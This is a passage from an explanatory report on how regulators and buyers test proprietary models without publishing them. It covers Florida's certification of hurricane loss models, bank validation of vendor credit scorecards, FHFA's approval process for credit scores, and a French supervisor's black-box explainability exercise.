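Testing can put a developer at a disadvantage even if nobody copies anything. Disclosure duties may apply to some firms and not to their competitors. For example, if a bank has to publish its list of inputs and an online lender competing for the same borrowers doesn't, the lender learns which facts the bank finds worth collecting. Requiring the same disclosures from every developer, as Florida's hurricane scheme does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a firm with an unusual idea still has more to lose than one with an ordinary model.

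An evaluator may also work for the developer's rivals. An audit firm that tests one lender's scorecard and later advises another lender can return every document and still remember that a particular input predicted default surprisingly well. A contract can forbid the firm to use what it learned, but a breach is hard to detect. Keeping the people who tested the model away from competing work for a fixed period is safer. The AI Act requires the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems to be independent of the developer and its competitors. This requirement does not cover credit-scoring systems, because under the Act their developers assess them themselves.

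Testing also costs a small lender more per application than a big one, because both need equally large tests. If an audit costs $200,000, a lender with 500,000 applications a year pays 40 cents for each, and one with 5,000 pays $40. The small lender may also have too few past applicants to fill the test file and have to buy or invent more records.

The AI Act tells assessment bodies to charge small firms lower fees, but this doesn't help a lender that has to do its own assessment. A regulator could do more by preparing one realistic file of applicants and lending it to every firm, though a file that many firms had seen could no longer be used to catch altered answers. Repeat tests add to the burden. If a certificate lapses whenever a lender changes a weight, a new lender still learning from its first loans will have to pay for testing more often than an established one whose formula has hardly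 changed in years.

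## How does Florida certify hurricane loss models without publishing them?

Florida has certified secret hurricane loss models since 1996, and insurers use them to set home insurance premiums. Reviewers get white-box access, normally at the developer's office, and take no copies with them. The public gets a description of the method, the results of many standard calculations, and the certification decision.

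### What a hurricane loss model computes

Claims records are a poor guide to hurricane risk, because the storms that do the most damage are rare. A model fills the gap with simulated storms. Its meteorological part generates a large set of hypothetical hurricanes, using probability distributions that the developer has fitted to past ones, and calculates the wind at each location. The vulnerability part turns wind speed into damage for each type of building, and the actuarial part applies the deductible and limits of the insurance policy. The main output is the loss cost, which is the expected yearly loss per $1,000 of insured value:

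loss cost = 1,000 × Σ (yearly frequency of storm × insured loss from storm) / insured value

An invented house insured for $100,000 shows the arithmetic, with three kinds of storm instead of thousands.

| Storm | Yearly frequency | Damage | Expected yearly loss, no deductible | Expected yearly loss, $2,000 deductible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | $1,000 | $100 | $0 |
| Strong | 0.02 | $10,000 | $200 | $160 |
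| Extreme | 0.004 | $50,000 | $200 | $192 |
| Total | | | $500 | $352 |

The loss cost is 5.00 without a deductible and 3.52 with one. The extreme storm accounts for two fifths of the $500 expected loss, but an insurer that covered the house for ten years would have a 96% chance of never seeing one. If the extreme storm were really twice as frequent, the expected loss would rise to $700.

Models also estimate the probable maximum loss, the level that losses reach or exceed once in a given number of years on average. For the invented house, the 250-year figure is $50,000. Insurers calculate the probable maximum loss for all their policies together, to see how large a loss they must be able to survive in one year.

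### Who decides, and why developers take part

The state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew caused far larger losses than insurers had planned for. The governing law, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* in the Florida Statutes (2025), is based on the requirement that home insurance rates be neither excessive nor inadequate. An insurer that files rates with the state must use methods or models that the commission has found accurate or reliable, and may not modify or adjust them. It may keep using a model for 120 days after the commission's acceptance expires. A developer whose model hasn't been accepted therefore has little to sell to insurers for their Florida rate filings. The state's Office of Insurance Regulation, not the commission, approves the rates themselves.

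The commission has twelve unpaid members. Six hold their seats through their posts or as actuaries for public bodies: the insurance consumer advocate, the director of emergency management, the head of the state-backed insurer Citizens, the operations chief of the state's hurricane catastrophe fund, and one actuary each from the fund's advisory council and the insurance regulator. The other six are an actuary from a large insurer and five academics, who cover insurance finance, statistics, computer system design, meteorology and structural engineering. No seat is reserved for a developer, but several belong to users of the models. Members must step aside if they, their relatives or their employers stand to gain or lose directly from a vote. The commission accepts that people with the right expertise will have less direct conflicts of interest.

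The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology had five of its twelve seats vacant in November 2025, including those for the meteorologist, the statistician and the computer scientist, according to its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025). A quorum is seven, so the commission could not have voted if any remaining member had been absent. The vacancies made it more dependent on its Professional Team, a group of outside experts in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing. The state hires these experts under contracts with a confidentiality clause. They inspect each model and report their findings before the commission votes.

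### One model's path to acceptance

Karen Clark & Company (KCC) submitted version 5.0 of its US hurricane model in November 2024. The commission reviewed it under the 2023 standards. The commission has since revised those standards, as it must in every odd-numbered year, but the main steps of the review are the same.

For every standard, a developer must first explain in writing how the model complies, answer a set of questions called disclosures, and fill in forms with the model's results. The disclosures are not supposed to require trade secrets. Where compliance depends on a secret, the developer describes it in general terms and promises to show it to the Professional Team. The developer's own experts sign certifications. If the submission succeeds, the commission posts the final version on its website.

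The commission then meets to list deficiencies and issues. A deficiency is missing or inadequate documentation, and a developer that doesn't correct it in time is dropped from the review. An issue concerns how the model works or whether its theory is sound, and the developer answers it during the on-site review and again before the commission. At its meeting on 3 January 2025, the commission found no deficiencies in KCC's submission but raised an issue about artificial intelligence.

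The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) describes the visit of 3–6 February. Five reviewers, two observers, a staff member and three commission members met 19 KCC staff and consultants. The reviewers had sent their questions in advance. They wanted to know why changes to the storm component alone had moved loss costs by up to 30% in several counties, when KCC's updates together had raised the state's average loss cost by only 2.1%.

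KCC traced the increase mainly to Hurricane Idalia, which struck the Big Bend coast of north Florida in 2023. Adding Idalia to the historical record raised the estimated frequency of hurricanes there by 20 to 30%. Storms in the new version also weakened more slowly over land in the north and faster in the south. The reviewers compared the landfall rates and the weakening with those in the previously accepted version. They also asked why updates to the vulnerability component had raised loss costs in Okaloosa and Leon counties but lowered them in neighbouring ones. They learned that the counties had different mixes of old and new buildings.

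In more routine checks, the reviewers read the résumés of new employees, examined how the software handles incomplete addresses, and reviewed KCC's method for ensuring that the central point of a postal district never falls in water. They also looked for signs that KCC had adjusted one component to cancel an error in another, and found none. The standards forbid such adjustments because two errors that cancel for past storms could make the model's results badly wrong for the next one.

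When KCC calculated the losses from past hurricanes for its submission, it failed to apply demand surge, the rise in the cost of building materials and labour after a major hurricane. The company had to redo two forms. The Professional Team reviewed how the mistake had happened and what KCC had done to prevent another. It confirmed that the error had not affected the model, the software platform or the other forms.

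The 2023 standards required most forms to be produced automatically but exempted Form A-2, one of the two that KCC had to redo. The 2025 instructions require a program or script to produce that form. KCC's mistake may or may not have prompted the change, but the new requirement is well suited to preventing mistakes of that kind. Anyone who relied on the uncorrected forms would have used figures that were too low.

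At the end of a visit, the Professional Team gives the developer a draft report. The developer can remove trade secrets and point out factual errors. If the team doesn't agree that a passage is secret, the passage goes into a sealed envelope that staff open only at the commission's closed meeting. The team may comment on a proposed correction but may not tell the developer how to fix a fault. If the team finds that the model breaks a standard, the developer can fix the problem and ask for another visit, argue its case before the commission, or withdraw.

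The commission discusses trade secrets in closed meetings and then votes in public. A majority of the members present must find that a model meets every standard, and a developer whose model fails has 30 days to appeal. Six organisations passed under the 2023 standards: KCC, Cotality, Impact Forecasting, Moody's, Verisk, and the university-led team behind the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model.

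The letter of acceptance names the model version, the software platforms and the options that insurers may select in a rate filing. For the current round, developers had until 1 November 2026 to make submissions. The commission will examine them in January 2027 and plans to vote between May and July. Acceptances will expire on 1 November 2029.

### What happens when an accepted model changes

A developer must tell the commission without delay if it discovers any difference between the accepted model and the one its clients use. The consequences depend on the size of the difference.

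| Effect of the difference | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No loss cost in any ZIP code changes, and no probable maximum loss | The developer documents it and the acceptance stands |
| Loss costs change by no more than 1% in every ZIP code, and no probable maximum loss changes at its third significant digit | The developer has 14 days to correct the model, or the commission suspends the acceptance |
| Any larger change | The commission suspends the acceptance at once and withdraws it if the developer has not corrected the model within 60 days |

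In the invented house's ZIP code, a loss cost of 5.00 could move to 5.05 without immediate suspension, but not to 5.06. These limits let developers correct small mistakes without a full review, and they are far more precise than a rule that simply requires approval for "material" changes. But somebody still has to notice the difference. Reviewers sometimes find one at the next review, but between reviews the developer is most likely to know, and its clients would have to stop using the model if the difference were large.

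### How the secrets stay with the developer

Florida has unusually broad laws on open government. Documents given to a public body are normally public records, and a meeting of two or more commission members about their work is normally open to anyone. Developers refused to discuss their secrets in such meetings because competitors could sit in the audience or order the transcript. In 2005 the legislature made an exception for trade secrets used in designing and constructing hurricane models. Florida law now exempts these secrets from disclosure and allows members to discuss them in a closed part of a meeting. The closed part must be recorded in full, but the recording is also exempt from disclosure.

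Recording the closed meeting matters because the meeting could be used to make a deal in private. Members cannot vote there and may discuss only trade secrets. If the developer uses public information to explain a trade secret, it must present that information again in the public session.

Everyone without authorisation leaves the room, and staff move anyone standing outside out of earshot. Reviewers and members can't have phones or laptops within reach, except for equipment needed to connect remote attendees. The developer hands out 18 numbered copies of its slides and collects them, along with everyone's notes, before anyone leaves.

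Reviewers on site take notes in official workbooks or on the developer's own materials, and the developer removes any workbook page that contains a trade secret. Before leaving, reviewers attest that they have deleted the developer's files from their computers and emptied the recycle bin. They may not pass trade secrets on to commission members, who can learn them only from the developer.

Someone who discloses or uses a trade secret without permission can owe the developer damages that cover both the developer's loss and the wrongdoer's gain. Stealing a trade secret can be a felony, and trafficking in one can be a more serious felony. These penalties matter because the Professional Team visits one competitor after another, and its members know more about the industry's secrets than any developer does. They promise not to use this knowledge to a developer's disadvantage, and they may not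 discuss other models while reviewing one.

A separate rule protects developers from uneven disclosure. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology says that if it wants a document from one developer on the public record, it must require that document from every developer, so that none is at a competitive disadvantage. For example, if the commission doubts how one model handles roof damage, it may not demand a public explanation from that developer alone. The rule applies the commission's Principle 12, which states only that reviews shall not restrict competition or thwart innovation. If the commission doesn't want to require the document from everyone, the developer can still explain the point privately to the reviewers.

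This is a sensible way to separate what reviewers need from what the public gets. Its drawback is that a question about one unusual model may get no public answer, or get one only after a revision of the standards that makes extra work for the developers of competing models.

### Testing with houses that don't exist

The reviewers supervise runs of the model during the visit because, according to the commission, a developer working alone could recalibrate its model just to get results that would please them. Reviewers can also inspect the data and code. A new standard in 2025 calls for "Code Dives", in which the developer traces a change from the written requirement through the design to the code and tests. The reviewers can ask for more Code Dives on the spot. These checks make it much harder for a developer to show reviewers a version of the model made just for the review.

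Form A-6 is a perturbation test on hypothetical buildings. The commission supplies 117 insurance policies for them, and the developer calculates the loss cost of each policy at a set of locations across Florida. One group of policies varies only the deductible, for example from zero to $10,000 on a wooden house built in 1989. Other groups vary the year of construction, the number of storeys or the strength of the building.

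The results have to make sense. All else equal, the loss cost must fall as the deductible rises, and it can't rise when the construction improves or the building code gets stricter. Masonry houses should generally cost less to insure than wooden ones, and inland counties less than coastal ones, though a developer may justify apparent exceptions. The results for the invented house pass the deductible test because the loss cost falls from 5.00 to 3.52.

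The test for strength changes many features of a house at once. The "weak" wooden house dates from 1980 and has a gable roof, small nails and unprotected windows. The "strong" one dates from 2007 and has a hip roof, larger nails, metal straps between roof and walls, and protected openings. A model may rank the two sensibly but still misestimate how much the straps or the roof shape reduce losses, so further forms change such features one at a time.

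Developers may keep the results in Form A-6 secret because they would help a competitor copy the model. The public gets Form A-1, which lists the loss costs of only three standard homes in every ZIP code. A competitor can copy those numbers, but the form doesn't include the simulated storms or damage curves that produced them.

Developers know the notional houses in advance, but a developer that adjusted its model to rank them correctly would have to hide the adjustment in code that the reviewers can read. Even so, sensible rankings are weak evidence that a model's losses are accurate, because a model that doubled every loss would rank the houses in the same order.

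### Testing with storms that never happened

Form S-6 varies the hurricane instead of the house. The commission provides 100 versions each of a category 1, a category 3 and a category 5 storm. Each storm moves due west across the coast of south-east Florida, and the developer runs the model for twelve hours of the storm's passage. The area is a grid of 840 points about three miles apart, 682 of them on land. Each land point has an identical $100,000 single-storey masonry house.

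Six inputs change from storm to storm:

- the pressure at the centre;
- the pressure far outside the storm;
- the radius of maximum wind, which is the distance from the centre to the strongest winds;
- the forward speed;
- the shape of the wind field;
- the factor that converts winds higher up into winds near the ground.

Developers can add a seventh input. The form uses Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the range of every input with 100 storms per category. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six inputs would take a million. For each input, the method divides the probability distribution into 100 slices of equal probability and takes one value from each slice. It then combines values of different inputs at random, so that each value appears in exactly one storm. In the category 5 set, central pressure and the radius of maximum wind are also mildly correlated.

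Varying the inputs together also reveals interactions. The analysis then asks how much each input affects the size of the loss and how much it contributes to uncertainty about the loss. For the effect on size, analysts fit a regression that gives the number of standard deviations by which the loss changes when an input rises by one standard deviation. For the contribution to uncertainty they calculate

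expected reduction = (Var(L) − average of Var(L | x)) / Var(L)

where L is the loss and x the input. This is the share of the variance in the loss that would disappear, on average, if somebody told the analyst the true value of x. The Professional Team demonstrated the method in 2001 with a stand-in for a developer's damage curves, and got these reductions:

| Input | Category 1 | Category 3 | Category 5 |
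|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of maximum wind | 16.9% | 43.7% | 88.7% |
| Shape of the wind field | 37.6% | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| Conversion to surface wind | 15.0% | 15.7% | 12.8% |
| Central pressure | 14.2% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Pressure outside the storm | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Forward speed | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In the strongest storms, almost all the uncertainty came from the radius of maximum wind, probably because a wider storm of that strength wrecks many more houses. Real models may give quite different results. If forward speed accounted for most of the loss in a developer's model, the reviewers would know to ask about it.

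Form S-6 takes a lot of work. In the current round, the only developers who have to submit it are new ones and existing ones whose changes to the wind field could affect the conclusions. Every developer must complete it again under the 2027 standards, and at least once in every two revisions after that. Developers who are exempt from the form must still carry out their own sensitivity and uncertainty analyses and show them to the reviewers.

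Some standards set exact numerical limits. A developer often runs the same model on more than one software platform, and the commission treats two platforms as equivalent only if no loss cost differs at the third decimal place and no probable maximum loss differs by more than 0.5%. For the invented house, a difference of 0.001 in the loss cost comes to ten cents a year. To limit random error from simulation, a developer also has to simulate enough storms that the standard error of each county's loss cost is below 2.5%.

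Both limits are far narrower than the uncertainty in what anyone knows about hurricanes. They ensure that an insurer gets the same answer from the same model every time, but they cannot show that the answer is right.

### Are the accepted models accurate?

The law requires the commission to judge whether models are "accurate or reliable" but doesn't define either word. The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets the standards, and a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results on repeated use, without known bias. It adds that accuracy can't mean exact agreement with known facts. Acceptance is therefore a judgement that experts built the model competently from current science, and is weaker evidence that the model will correctly predict next year's losses.

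The historical record is too short to show precisely how often the strongest hurricanes strike Florida. The commission's reference list covers 125 years, with no Florida landfall in 74 of them. Only three hurricanes struck the state at category 5: the Labor Day storm of 1935, Andrew in 1992 and Michael in 2018. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about once in 200 years to once in 14. Developers can narrow this range with physics and data on storms from elsewhere, but doing so requires judgement. KCC, for instance, raised the intensities of past hurricanes to allow for climate change since they struck. A developer that made no such adjustment would get a lower estimate from the same storms, and the current standards permit either approach.

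Accepted models can disagree widely because the commission reviews each one independently and doesn't require it to agree with a rival's. In KCC's review, a couple of additional hurricane seasons and the resulting changes moved loss costs by up to 30% in some counties, and the commission accepted the model both before and after. Models from different developers have less in common than two versions of the same model, so they could easily differ by more.

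One of the scheme's strengths is that anyone, such as a consumer group, can check how far the accepted models differ without seeing their code. All developers calculate losses for the same insured properties, using data from the state's catastrophe fund, and publish the results by county in the same format.

Comparing models with actual losses is harder. Developers must show that their models reproduce the claims from past hurricanes without bias, using data from more than two insurers, including Citizens. The current standards list Irma, Michael and Ian, and also Helene and Milton where data exist. But the standards require developers to use insurers' claims when they build their damage curves. If developers use the same claims for both, a good match shows that the curves fit those claims, but not that they would have predicted the losses. Developers may also keep the comparison with Citizens'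 claims secret, although they must publish similar comparisons for other insurers.

The long-run average is an even weaker test. Under the standards, the difference between the historical and modelled average yearly loss must be statistically reasonable. If the standard deviation of yearly losses is three times their mean, which is plausible when most years have no loss, the 95% margin of error on the historical average is about 53% even with 125 years of data, so a model that overstated the average yearly loss by 40% could pass.

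A better back-test would take the model version accepted before a hurricane, run it with the storm's measured track and intensity, and compare its predicted losses with the claims that followed. The acceptance letters already identify that version. This would test the wind and damage parts of the model but not its estimate of how often such storms occur, which would take centuries to check. The comparison would also have to account for lawsuits and claims practices, which affect how much insurers pay.

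### Choosing among the accepted models

An insurer must use an accepted model unaltered, but the statute doesn't specify which one. It expressly lets insurers use a straight average of several models' results for flood insurance, but has no such provision for hurricanes. An insurer could therefore run its policies through several models and base its rate filing on the one that supports the highest premium.

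An insurer that picks the highest estimate from several models can raise premiums even if every model is sound. Suppose six models are right on average and their errors for one insurer's policies are independent, with a standard deviation of 15%. The highest of the six estimates would then be about 19% too high on average. The models probably share some errors because they all start from much the same storms, which would make the overestimate smaller. An insurer that wanted its worst-case losses to look small could instead pick the lowest estimate.

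Certification can't prevent an insurer from choosing the approved model that supports the highest rates, because each model is reviewed on its own merits. The cost of licensing several models discourages this, as does the risk of losing customers by charging too much. The Office of Insurance Regulation is a more direct check, since it still has to decide whether the rates are excessive. To do that well, it needs a loss estimate that the insurer didn't choose.

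A team led by Florida International University built the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model with state funding, and the Office uses it to examine rate filings. The commission has accepted it under every set of standards since 2006, using the same tests that commercial models must pass. If an insurer's chosen model gives a loss cost of 7 for a group of houses and the public model gives 5, the Office has reason to ask for an explanation, and the law lets it see the private developer's trade secrets in confidence.

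The public model could be the one that is wrong. It relies on much the same record of past storms as the others, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Its developers have published much of their method, which shows that a model can meet Florida's standards without keeping its workings secret. But public money funded that model, whereas a company has to recover its costs from insurers, who could use a copy instead if the company published its model.

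## How do lenders check scoring models whose formulas the vendors keep secret?

A bank that licenses a credit model from another company usually can't read the code in the developer's office, as Florida's reviewers can, although the bank bears the losses if the model is wrong. It has to judge a vendor model (one that it buys or licenses, often without the code or formula) from whatever the vendor chooses to show. *Validating Vendor Models*, an account by the consultancy RiskSpan of its work for clients, says that validators often can't interview the developer or read the code, and that they lack the data behind the model.

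### What American bank supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking supervisors, the OCC and the FDIC, issued new guidance on the harm that wrong or misused models can do to a bank. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7, the standard text since April 2011.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* accepts that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology for a vendor's model that it would have for its own. It still calls for someone inside or outside the bank to validate the model. The bank should understand the model's design, the data behind it and how well it performs, and should keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. If the vendor customises the model, the bank should document and justify the changes.

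The section is only two paragraphs long and leaves out some practical advice from the old 2011 guidance. That guidance told banks that couldn't see the code to rely more on sensitivity tests and comparisons with other models. RiskSpan notes that it also told them to keep enough knowledge in-house to cope if the vendor went out of business or stopped supporting the model.

SR 26-2 is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they depend heavily on complex models. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that used a large language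 model to assess loan applications would therefore have to work out suitable controls itself. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

Simple scorecards are a borderline case. The guidance defines a model as a "complex" method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and it excludes simple arithmetic. Anyone can calculate a score on paper with the invented lender's formula, but the lender needed statistics to find the weights, so a bank would be rash to treat such a scorecard as exempt from the guidance.

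The agencies also ask for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts who have enough influence to get a model changed. That is hard to achieve with a vendor model, because the bank's experts can't make the vendor fix the faults they find. They can adjust the output, restrict the model's use or recommend another vendor. The guidance doesn't give the bank a right to see anything, so the bank's access depends on its contract with the vendor. If 200 banks license one model, 200 teams may check it separately, each with less access than Florida's single team has.

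### Validating a model without its code

A bank that licenses a scorecard may receive only a probability of default for each applicant. It can start checking the model with the vendor's documentation, which should say what the model predicts, for whom, and from which years of data. A score built to predict serious arrears within two years may be a poor guide to the risk of a seven-year loan. The bank needs the dates so that it can avoid testing the model on loans the vendor used to build it, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

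The bank can then run the model on its own past borrowers. Lenders often measure how well a score separates good borrowers from bad with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS:

KS = largest value, over all scores s, of (share of defaulters scoring s or less − share of repayers scoring s or less)

A score that ranks people at random gets about 0, and one that ranks every defaulter below every repayer gets 1. The table shows 1,000 invented borrowers, 100 of whom defaulted.

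| Score band | Repaid | Defaulted | Repayers in this band or lower | Defaulters in this band or lower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90 | 40 | 10% | 40% | 0.30 |
| Second | 180 | 30 | 30% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Third | 270 | 20 | 60% | 90% | 0.30 |
| Highest | 360 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The KS is 0.40, but with only 100 defaults the margin of error is about ±0.09. A bank with few defaults can't use the KS to tell a good vendor model from a mediocre one, however many loans it has made.

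The figure is more useful when compared with a simpler model's. The bank can fit a plain regression to part of its loan records and test both models on the rest. If the regression gets 0.39, the bank has little reason to pay for a secret formula. If the vendor's model does much better, the bank should look at the borrowers whom the two models rank most differently and check which model ranked them more accurately. SR 26-2 mentions this kind of benchmarking as a practical alternative when examining a model's theory isn't feasible.

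The KS depends only on how the model ranks borrowers, so a good KS doesn't show that the probabilities are correct. Doubling every probability would leave it unchanged. Suppose the vendor's model gave these borrowers an average default probability of 6%, but 10% of them defaulted. If the model were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the share defaulting would rarely fall outside 4.5% to 7.5%, so the model is too optimistic for this bank. The bank can correct the level itself by raising the predictions, which bankers call an overlay. The bank learns nothing from this comparison about the applicants it refused.

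How a bank can test a model's sensitivity to its inputs depends on the product it bought. With a custom scorecard, the bank can submit altered applications. As few as four could reveal the whole formula, so the vendor may want a contract that forbids copying. A bank that buys an ordinary credit score has less than black-box access. It names a person, and a credit bureau (a company that keeps files on people's borrowing) runs the model on that person's file. The bank can't add a late payment to the file to see how the score changes, but it can compare real people with similar files or check the reason codes that come with a score. If the reason given is late payments and the file contains none, something is wrong with the data or the model.

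After the bank starts using the model, it has to watch for changes in the borrowers and in the model. For a custom model, it can keep a fixed set of invented applications and resubmit them every month. If the scores change, the vendor has altered something. This test is inexpensive and works even if the vendor forgets to announce an update. It doesn't show whether an unchanged model still predicts defaults accurately. The bank learns that only as loans go bad, and by then it may have made two more years of loans with the same model.

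### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test a credit score

In the US mortgage market, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, do much of this checking on behalf of thousands of lenders. For decades they required a score from "Classic FICO", a set of three models from the company FICO, one at each of the big credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). A 2018 law lets the two companies require a score only if they have validated and approved the model behind it. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which now operates as US Federal Housing, set out the procedure in *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019), part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

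| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish their requirements and invite applications | 120 days to apply in the first round |
| Initial review | They check that each application is complete | 60 days to tell the applicant what is missing |
| Credit score assessment | They test the score by itself for accuracy, reliability and integrity | 180 days, plus up to 60 more |
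| Business assessment | They consider fairness, costs, competition and how the score works in their own systems | 240 days |
| Decision | FHFA approves or rejects what each company proposes | 45 days, which FHFA may extend |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Joint Enterprise Credit Score Solicitation* (2020) required applicants to describe their models in detail without handing over the formulas. Applicants had to describe the data sources, the statistical techniques, the number of variables, the development sample and the treatment of items such as medical debts and bankruptcies. They also had to say whether the weights were the same at every credit bureau and explain any differences, but they did not have to give the weights themselves in that answer.

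The models also stayed at the credit bureaus, where they already ran. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sent the bureaus the names of past borrowers and the relevant dates. The bureaus pulled the old credit files from their archives, ran each vendor's model on them and returned the scores. The two companies then matched the scores with what had happened to the loans.

This arrangement protects the code well, but each company also received the credit files behind the scores. That gave it the inputs and outputs of a secret model for a very large number of people, probably enough to train a close imitation. The only protection is a promise in the solicitation not to use an applicant's data to reverse engineer its model. That may be enough for two closely supervised companies that don't sell credit scores, but a vendor would be unwise to accept the same promise from a rival.

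### The tests of accuracy and fairness

To pass the first round, a model needed a KS of at least 0.35 on loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought between July 2016 and June 2017. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years of the purchase. The invented bank's vendor would pass with its KS of 0.40, although the margin of error extends below 0.35. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have far more loans, so chance affects their test results much less.

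The model also had to stay accurate on loans from March 2009 to February 2010, when the economy was much weaker. This check is sensible because a mortgage buyer has little use for a score that works only in good years. But it leaves out loans from 2006 and 2007, which performed worst in the financial crisis. The third requirement, "integrity", was that the model use relevant data that reasonably cover a borrower's credit history.

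The benchmark was based on how Classic FICO performed on the same recent loans. Lenders had already used Classic FICO to help choose those borrowers, so many of the people it ranked lowest were missing. Without these easiest cases, its KS, and therefore the benchmark, was probably lower than it would have been among all applicants. In later rounds, a new model has to be more accurate than the one in use, and the same effect would favour the new model. But a new model gains nothing in the test from identifying reliable borrowers whom Classic FICO would have excluded. Lenders would have to lend to some of those people to find out how well the new score works for them.

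On fairness, an applicant's senior compliance officer had to certify that the model used no characteristic based directly on race, sex or another protected trait, or "highly correlated solely" with one. The word "solely" makes this condition weak. A developer could certify a model that used income, because income correlates with repayment as well as with race. The certification also doesn't cover the model's results.

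Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac therefore made their own assessment of whether some groups received lower or less accurate scores than others, and whether this differed near the eligibility cut-offs, where a few points can decide whether somebody gets a loan. They also included applications for loans they never bought, which partly makes up for the missing borrowers in the accuracy test. But the solicitation sets no numerical limit on gaps between groups, and it places the assessments under attorney–client privilege, so the public learns that a model passed but not how different groups fared. As with COMPAS, the need to protect the formula does not justify withholding error rates by group.

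### Competition between the score makers

The three big credit bureaus own VantageScore, FICO's main rival, and FHFA had to decide whether that should disqualify it. The agency's draft rule would have barred developers that shared an owner with a supplier of the consumer data used to build and test their models. FHFA's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019) dropped the ban. Instead, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac consider ownership and its effect on competition, among other factors, in the business assessment.

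Banning VantageScore would have left FICO with no serious competitor, so dropping the proposed ban was reasonable. But the credit bureaus that own VantageScore also run their rivals' models during the test, and each applicant has to make its own commercial arrangements with them. A newcomer's model must be in production at three or more bureaus by the business assessment, which gives VantageScore's owners considerable influence over who can compete with it.

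Other conditions also favour established firms. An applicant needs at least three years in business and evidence that lenders already use its score. In 2020 it had to pay $200,000 up front to each of the two companies, and Fannie Mae expected to charge as much as $450,000 more. These rules screen out unreliable vendors, but they also make it very hard for a small developer with a better formula to get it tested.

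FHFA approved Classic FICO in November 2020, and FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 in October 2022. Both new models use trended data, which show how a borrower's balances have changed over time, and can consider rent payments. Both exceeded the required thresholds, according to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), but approval did not put them into use. FHFA first planned to require both new scores on every loan, then decided in July 2025 to let lenders choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO. A limited rollout of VantageScore 4.0 opened in April 2026, and all approved lenders could use it from 9 September.

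FICO 10T has moved more slowly. Lenders and investors wanted to see how the new scores would have performed on past loans before relying on them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore's historical scores in July 2024. FICO agreed to release its own only in December 2025, which removed the last obstacle to using the new models, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement* (2025). The FICO scores came out in July 2026 and cover loans bought from April 2013 to September 2025. Anyone can now compare the two models on millions of real loans without seeing either formula. The published scores come with loan data rather than full credit files, so they are much less useful for copying a model than the material Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac received.

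On 24 November 2026, the regulator published a timetable for FICO 10T. A pilot is to begin in December 2027 and a limited rollout in April 2028. All lenders should be able to use the score from September 2028, when Classic FICO will retire (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). These dates are targets and may change. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both new scores from January 2027 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*).

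Approval covers a specific version of a model. VantageScore released version 5.0 in July 2026 (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*), but version 4.0 is the one lenders may use for these loans. Because the process is long, nearly six years will have passed since FICO 10T's approval by the time it is in general use, and the loans in its main accuracy test will be more than eleven years old.

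Letting lenders choose a score also creates the problem Florida has with insurers who can choose among hurricane models. A lender may pick either score for each loan but must use the same one for every borrower on that loan. Once quotes an executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage who gave the example of borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, and said the difference could save them thousands of dollars in fees. Other borrowers, often those with long credit histories, score lower on VantageScore.

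If each score typically had an error of 20 points, independent of the other's, a lender that always used the higher score would overstate creditworthiness by about 11 points on average, or by less if the two models share some errors. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac aligned their upfront fees across the two models at the end of September 2026. This makes pricing more consistent, but a lender can still gain by choosing whichever score gives a borrower the lower fee.

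### What French teams learned from nine black boxes

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could compare scores with how real loans turned out. In the summer of 2021, France's banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR, ran an exercise to see how much outsiders could learn about a model by querying it. Four banks trained models on real data to predict which personal loans would default. The supervisor then packaged nine of the models as black boxes (Dupont, 2022, *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*).

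| Box | Inputs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Boosted decision trees, a neural network, and a model combining boosted trees with a random forest |
| B | 63 | A regulatory model made of several logistic regressions, and two random forests |
| C | 322 | A random forest |
| D | 8 | Boosted decision trees, and a combination of three such models |

Teams of professionals and students could query the models but not see inside them. The banks supplied files of realistic, anonymised borrowers for the teams to submit, and the models returned a probability of default. Slow replies limited the number of queries. Each session lasted two days, and at the end the teams had five minutes to explain their findings to a jury.

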